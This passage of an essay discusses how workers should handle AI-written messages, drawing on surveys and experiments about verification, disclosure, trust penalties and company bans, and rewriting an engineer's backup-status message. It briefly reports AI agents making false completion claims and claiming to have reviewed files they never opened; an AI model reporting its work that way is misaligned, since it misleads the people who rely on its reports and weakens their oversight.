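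Agents are easier to check than people, but that doesn't make them more accurate. None of the studies of false completion claims included a human comparison group. The nearest comparison is *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), which covers 33,596 pull requests by agents and 6,618 by people. People's descriptions matched the changes they summarised slightly better, with a similarity score of 0.88 against 0.86 for agents. These scores don't measure whether a description is true, and one that closely matches a change can still include a false claim that somebody tested it.

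Agents also don't always include the evidence a reader needs. *VeeReview* (2026) looked in agents' pull requests for signs that someone had checked the result against the original requirement, and found none in 71.6% of the cases where it expected them. Human agreement on this classification was weak, so the figure is only a rough guide. Even a complete record leaves some questions open:

| Claim | Record that would support it | What the record leaves open |
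|---|---|---|
| "I tested it" | Test output with the date and version | Whether the test resembled real use |
| "The fix is live" | Version number from the running system | Whether the fix solved the problem |
| "We reviewed the contract" | A marked-up copy, or a log of the pages opened | Whether anyone understood the terms |
| "All comments were addressed" | A list matching each comment to a change | Whether the changes answer the comments |
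| "Finance agreed to a rehearsal" | A recording of the meeting | Whether finance understood what it was agreeing to |

To answer the questions in the last column, the manager usually needs to ask someone who did the work or examined the result. She can see from the backup log that the restore finished on Monday with forty warnings. If the engineer has read the warnings, he can tell her whether any of them is a reason to postpone Friday's switch.

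## What must a sender do for AI-written words to count as their own?

The engineer can vouch for a chatbot's account of the restore if he has read the forty warnings. If he hasn't, telling his manager that he used a chatbot won't help her decide about Friday. Reading and checking a draft does much to make it the sender's own word. Disclosing the use of AI lets the recipient know only where the wording came from.

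People who receive AI-supported work mention checking far more often than disclosure. For *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, researchers interviewed 22 Microsoft employees and then surveyed 1,534 in July and August 2026. Respondents could also describe what they considered good and bad practice when a colleague uses AI on work that reaches them. Of the 1,018 who did, 991 gave answers the researchers could classify. The table shows the main duties they mentioned, and one answer could count towards several.

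| What the sender should do | People who mentioned it | Share of the 991 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the work and verify it | 630 | 63.6% |
| Be able to judge it and answer for it | 216 | 21.8% |
| Not leave the recipient to check, shorten or redo it | 187 | 18.9% |
| Challenge the model's answer | 165 | 16.6% |
| Disclose that AI was involved, and how much | 118 | 11.9% |
| Fit the work to its project and audience | 96 | 9.7% |
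| Make a person accountable for checks that fit the stakes | 87 | 8.8% |
| Keep their own voice | 59 | 6.0% |
| Not hand personal messages to AI, or use it to profile colleagues | 58 | 5.9% |
| Say what they checked | 48 | 4.8% |

Respondents wrote whatever came to mind, so the 11.9% who mentioned disclosure did so without a prompt. Many others might have agreed with it if asked. About 70% of respondents used AI several times a day, so the complaints don't come from people who avoid it. But all the respondents work for one company, and roughly nine in ten of the 20,000 employees invited didn't reply. The researchers expect the findings to apply better to other large technology companies than to small or regulated ones.

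### Read it, check it and be able to explain it

Respondents used "reading" to mean going through the whole text before sending it, and "verifying" to mean comparing its claims with facts, figures or sources, or running the code. Reading the backup message takes a few seconds and would show the engineer that the draft gives a day he never mentioned. He has to open the restore log to verify the day.

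The 216 people who wanted senders to answer for their work expected them to understand it well enough to explain it, not just read it quickly. They did not accept "I dunno, [AI] generated it" as a reply to a question. One respondent described a colleague who used AI to summarise a document and then asked the document's author whether the summary was correct. The duty to explain is roughly the one Brandom attaches to assertion.

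Some said that AI use was legitimate only if the sender could have judged the result without help. Taken strictly, this would stop people from using AI for things they can't do themselves. The researchers suggest a more workable rule, that senders who lack the expertise to judge the work should say it needs review and arrange for somebody else to review it.

A second AI doesn't necessarily count as that reviewer. One respondent complained that colleagues sometimes "reviewed" code by running a generic AI check that the code's author could have run. The 165 people who wanted senders to challenge the model also objected to colleagues who used its answer to win an argument. One was annoyed that a co-worker had used AI legal analysis to dispute a point in the respondent's own field. If the manager asks whether "cleanly" is the right word and the engineer answers by citing Claude, he has given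 her no reason to believe that it is.

### Why "please verify" is not enough

Fourteen respondents objected to colleagues who sent unchecked AI text with a warning to verify it. One felt that the sender was "subcontracting the work to ME". The blogger whose teammate sent him an unread AI critique had the same complaint. A sender who does this leaves the checking to the recipient, usually without saying which parts need attention, though the warning is honest and the recipient is safer with it than without it.

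Asking someone to verify something can also be good practice. Suppose the engineer writes, "I checked the restore times against the log, but I can't judge whether the contract lets us take finance offline on a weekday. Could you check clause 4?" He has checked what he could and asks the manager only about something she is better placed to judge. If he had just written "AI-generated, please verify", she would have had to check the restore times as well.

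A small group of 17 respondents accepted rough AI work as long as the sender said how rough it was. For example, a colleague might label something as a quick prototype and list what they will test before the next version. One interviewee thought people who ask for work should likewise say how much thought they expect. The manager could tell the engineer, "I need a date that I can give finance." The engineer would then know that it isn't good enough to have a chatbot turn "soon" into a weekday.

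By contrast, 50 people (5.0%) rejected special disclosure. Some thought AI had become too ordinary to mention, and others thought that not using it was a professional failing. A few blamed employers that require or reward AI use. One of them wrote that technical designs had gone from "babblespeak with poor grammar to babblespeak with better grammar" since everyone began using AI for them.

It is reasonable not to disclose AI use that only improved the wording, since nobody discloses a spellchecker. The case for disclosure is stronger when the recipient would check the text differently if they knew how the sender produced it. Without that information, recipients look for clues. In the Microsoft survey, 149 people described AI work that showed no sign of human attention, and about half pointed to stock phrasing or formatting. Such clues are unreliable because removing a long dash takes little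 care, and careful senders may leave one in.

### What it costs to admit using AI

In 13 experiments reported in *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), participants consistently trusted people who disclosed using AI less than those who made no such disclosure. The tasks ranged from communication to data analysis and art, and the people who disclosed included supervisors, subordinates, professors and analysts. Schilke and Reimann attribute the difference to legitimacy, roughly whether other people consider a way of working proper.

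Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, it fell even when people softened the disclosure by saying that they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed the output. When Schilke and Reimann combined their results, they found a smaller drop among participants who liked technology and thought AI accurate.

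Workers seem to expect colleagues to think less of them for using AI. Jessica Reif, a doctoral student at Duke University, became interested in the subject after employees told her they hesitated to use AI because of how colleagues would react, according to PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price*. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants. People expected colleagues to think them less competent and less motivated if they used AI, and other participants did judge AI users that way.

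*Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), an earlier summary of the research, reports that AI users made a worse impression than employees who had received help from other sources. This suggests that getting help doesn't by itself explain why they looked less able. The research also included a hiring task in which participants had a financial reason to choose well. Participants who didn't use AI themselves hired AI users less often.

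*The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,026 engineers assessed identical code. Those who believed its author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower on average. This may be fair, since code written with AI is weaker evidence of its author's skill, even if the code is just as good. But that reasoning can't explain why the penalty was larger for women and older workers, since their code was the same and had supposedly been written the same way.

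Samuel Meyers, Roman Briker and Yochanan Bigman published six studies in *The Leadership Quarterly* in 2026. In one of them, supervisors had to decide whether to trust an employee's report, knowing whether the employee had used AI. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* that they trusted 68% of employees who hadn't used AI and only 24% of those who had. Their decision wasn't based on the quality of the work.

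Blizovsky (2026), writing on the Israeli science site *Hayadan*, describes the design in more detail. Five of the studies were economic games in which participants could gain or lose real money by trusting someone, and the first two had 392 and 601 participants. The sixth was a field study of academic advisers who assessed real work by graduate students. The game results are harder to dismiss than answers on a rating scale because distrust could cost participants money.

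But the 68% and 24% come from one experiment and measure how often supervisors trusted employees, not how often the employees deserved it. The manager shouldn't conclude from them that she can trust only a quarter of AI-written updates.

The type of message also affects how people judge a sender's use of AI. HR Dive describes a survey of 1,100 US professionals about supervisors who write with AI. More than eight in ten considered a supervisor sincere when the supervisor used only a little AI help, but between 40% and 52% did when the supervisor used a lot. Respondents were more comfortable with AI in routine messages, such as meeting reminders, than in messages meant to maintain a relationship. In *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, the University of Kent describes research in which people criticised AI use much less for practical jobs, such as writing code or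 organising schedules, than for social ones.

The engineer can therefore expect a smaller penalty for an AI-written backup report than for an AI-written condolence note. This is consistent with the objections of the 58 Microsoft respondents who opposed using AI in personal messages or in judging colleagues. One of them mentioned retirement notes, where the sender's attention is part of what the recipient is meant to receive.

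### Is it safer to say nothing?

In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, people were trusted less when a third party exposed their AI use than when they disclosed it themselves. A sender who cares only about reputation has to weigh the certain, smaller loss of trust from disclosure against the possible, larger loss from exposure. If exposure lost them twice as much trust as disclosure, for example, hiding would lose them less on average whenever the chance of exposure was below 50%. Many senders probably think their chance is well below that.

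But this calculation leaves out the recipient, who may act on a wrong date whether or not anyone finds out a chatbot wrote the message. The chance of exposure also depends largely on the sender, not just on luck. An engineer who sends a draft unread will probably give himself away when his manager asks about "Tuesday". If he has checked the message and can explain it, she may never wonder who wrote it, and he will have less to be embarrassed about if she finds out.

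Employers could make disclosure compulsory. Schilke and Reimann suggest in the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* that the threat of exposure could persuade people to comply if the employer enforces the rule strictly, for instance with AI detectors. Using detectors would be risky for people writing in a second language. Marie Boran's column *The fight against AI workslop* (2026) mentions a 2023 Stanford study in which seven detectors flagged 61% of essays by non-native English speakers as AI-written but made almost no mistakes on essays by students born in the United States. Detectors may have improved since, but a false accusation could damage trust in an honest employee more than disclosure would have.

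An employer can also try to reduce the penalty. Blizovsky reports that Meyers and colleagues found supervisors still trusted AI users less when the organisation merely allowed AI, but that the difference was no longer statistically significant when it explicitly encouraged AI. Tangermann writes that the penalty persists even where employers encourage AI. Blizovsky's account is probably more precise, since it includes the researchers' own chart of the policy results. A smaller penalty may remain, because a difference that isn't statistically significant isn't necessarily zero.

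Schilke and Reimann likewise think that treating AI use as normal at work might reduce the loss of trust, though they don't know whether that loss will fade by itself. But if encouraging AI use makes managers trust users more without making users check more, managers will make different mistakes. Encouragement would work better alongside an agreement about what people must check before they send something.

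### What a recipient learns from each remedy

People have proposed many ways to make AI-written messages more trustworthy, and recipients learn quite different things from each. In the table, we assume that the sender is honest.

| Remedy | What the manager learns | What she still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| "Written with AI" | A model supplied some of the words | Whether the engineer read them |
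| A statement of what he checked | Which claims he compared with which records | Whether the remaining claims are true |
| The prompt or notes | What he told the model | Anything he left out |
| A short summary in his own words | What he thinks is important | How he knows it |
| A conversation | Whether he can explain and defend the message | Anything he doesn't know himself |
| A company ban on AI messages | That he chose the words | Whether he checked the facts |

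A bare label is the easiest remedy, but recipients may read more into it than the sender intended. In *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026) interviewed 13 teachers, four administrators and one student in Punjab, Pakistan. One question was whether a teacher who uses AI to draft essay feedback and then edits it should tell the students. Participants treated disclosure as information about whether the teacher had reviewed the work. If the manager reads a label the same way, she may take "written with AI" to mean that the engineer hasn't checked the message, even when he has. But because the study included only one student, the answers mostly show how senders expect recipients to react.

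Senders can remove this ambiguity by stating what they checked. In a good example, Boran ends her column by explaining that Claude found studies and summarised background material, and that she read the studies, double-checked the facts and rewrote them in her own voice. A credit line published by George Fox University (2026) is also unusually open. It names Gemini and one of the people who edited the result, and it quotes the prompt, which asked for an article based on a webinar recording. But readers can't tell from it whether anyone compared the article with the recording.

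The Microsoft researchers propose attaching a short handoff summary to AI-supported work. It would list who is accountable, what AI contributed, who checked what, which questions remain open and what the recipient needs to do. They suggest that AI could draft this summary from the work history for the sender to confirm and complete. But the sender should probably write the part about checking, because AI agents often claim to have reviewed files they never opened, and a busy sender could carelessly approve that claim.

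No published experiment seems to test whether a specific list of checks restores trust or helps recipients avoid mistakes. Schilke and Reimann's result for "a human reviewed this" suggests that such a list may not restore trust, but that assurance is general and gives the recipient nothing to examine. If an engineer writes "I compared the date with the restore log", his manager can open the log herself, and she can hold him responsible for the claim if he didn't look.

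Sending the prompt instead of the finished text works well when the prompt contains everything the sender has to say. If the engineer had sent his manager "the backup is fine and we're switching soon", the message would have been vague, but it would not have included the invented Tuesday or given her a Friday date to pass on to finance. She could have asked what "fine" meant. The George Fox prompt would be useless to a reader without the recording, because it contains none of the article's content. Prompts can also include confidential material or run to dozens of messages. *Stop Sloppypasta* suggests sharing the prompt as well as the result, which gives the recipient more to read.

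The closest thing to a test is a survey experiment in PsyPost's *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere*. All participants read a manager's email, but only some saw the prompt behind it, so the experiment couldn't show what would happen if the manager had sent only the prompt.

A short summary in the sender's own words can introduce a longer AI document or replace it. To write one for his manager, an engineer has to decide what matters to her, which a long AI draft often fails to make clear. *Stop Sloppypasta* tells senders to cut a response down to its useful part and to share any longer AI text as a link, so that it doesn't crowd out the conversation. A short summary can still be wrong, and a chatbot can write one too. But it is harder for a sender to avoid questions about a summary than about five pages, because the recipient can question every line of it in a minute.

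A call gives the manager the most information about what the engineer understands, because she can ask questions he didn't expect and follow up on vague answers. It takes time from both of them, so it makes more sense for a date that affects another department than for a routine update. It also tests the engineer's knowledge, not the server, and he can clearly explain a test that was flawed. Experiments haven't yet compared calls, summaries and statements of what was checked as ways of clarifying AI-written messages.

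### Can a company just ban it?

Some bosses no longer accept these half-measures. Tangermann describes a *Business Insider* report from November 2026 about the chief executive of a technology recruiting company who banned AI-written messages from internal communication after being flooded with them on Slack. Another chief executive, whom *Inc* magazine didn't name, threatened to "fire the next person" who sent unedited ChatGPT text.

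If everybody obeyed such a ban, recipients could again treat a colleague's wording as evidence of what the colleague thinks. The engineer could no longer send a date that a chatbot had supplied and he hadn't seen. But he could still write "Tuesday" from memory and be wrong, so the manager would know the claim was the engineer's but not whether it was true.

Some people will break a ban on AI. One of the law firms whose filings cited invented cases had a rule against AI at the time. A ban also gives people who use AI anyway a stronger reason to keep quiet about it. If the manager assumes that the ban works, she will trust a pasted message more than she should. The reports about these companies don't cover whether messages became clearer after the rules changed.

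A ban on all AI writing would also prevent uses that help recipients, such as translation for the German engineer or spelling help for a colleague with dyslexia. A company could instead ban sending AI text that the sender hasn't read. That rule is closer to what most of the complaints are about, but managers would find it harder to enforce.

Recipients have begun to set such a rule themselves. In August 2026 an X user posted "AI;DR", short for "AI; didn't read", and received more than 16,000 likes. Rick Manelius, a start-up executive who is enthusiastic about AI, has since adopted AI;DR as a policy towards people who don't review and edit what they send him. The policy saves the recipient time and makes the sender bear the consequences of skipping that work. But the recipient has to guess who skipped the review, and will sometimes ignore a careful colleague whose prose sounds like a chatbot's.

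### The backup message, rewritten

The Microsoft survey best supports having the sender read the draft, then check the claims that matter, and then say what remains uncertain. The survey shows what recipients ask for but doesn't establish what prevents misunderstandings. Still, each step would have caught a specific fault in the backup message, and none takes long.

The choices made by the teachers in Punjab suggest how to divide the job between the engineer and the chatbot. Nine of the 13 accepted AI drafts or substantial help with lesson plans, but none let AI draft the learning objectives. They were willing to hand over a part of their work when they could check the result against a textbook or marking scheme. The engineer can check the day of the test and the number of warnings against the restore log. No log can show whether Friday is realistic, so the engineer has to decide that before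 a chatbot writes anything about it.

Suppose he opens the log and finds that the restore finished on Monday with forty warnings. He reads them, compares some restored files with the originals, and realises that nobody has tested the login. He gives the chatbot notes on all this and corrects its draft. The original message was "We tested the backup on Tuesday and it restored cleanly. We will switch over on Friday." The new one could be:

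> I restored Sunday's backup to the spare server on Monday. I read all 40 warnings in the attached log, and they concern old file permissions, not missing data. I also compared 20 restored invoices with the originals, and they matched. I haven't tested whether finance can log in. I'll test that on Thursday morning and ring you by noon. If it works, we'll switch over on Friday at 2 pm. Please don't give finance a firm date before I ring. Claude tidied the wording of my notes.

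He now writes "I" instead of "we" about the test because he ran it himself. He keeps "we" for the switch, which is fine if his team has agreed to it. He has cut "cleanly", and the manager can see what he found and why he isn't worried. He now promises Friday only conditionally, but promises her a phone call whatever the test shows. If she asks about any of this, he can answer without going back to the chatbot.

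He could leave out the sentence about Claude. The experiments suggest that he may lose some trust by including it, and Claude contributed no facts or decisions that the manager needs to examine. *Stop Sloppypasta* lets people send AI-assisted text as their own once they have read, verified and edited it, though it prefers that they add a note. He should keep the sentence if his company requires disclosure, and he shouldn't deny using Claude if she asks. If the draft still contained a claim he hadn't checked, he would need to say which one, because mentioning Claude wouldn't be enough.

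The new message is nearly six times as long as the original. If the manager doesn't want that much detail, he can type a shorter one himself:

> Monday's restore gave 40 warnings, all harmless. Friday depends on a login test. I'll ring you by noon on Thursday.

This is only four words longer than the chatbot's version, and she can plan her week around it. He can send the log and details if she asks.

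Sometimes the engineer won't have time to check anything before his manager needs an answer. He can still send her something he is able to stand behind:

> The log shows that the restore finished on Monday with 40 warnings. I haven't read them yet, so please don't promise finance Friday. I'll go through them this afternoon and ring you at four.

She learns less about the backup from this message than she seemed to from the original, but it contains only what the engineer knows or intends to do. She can wait until four o'clock to tell finance anything.
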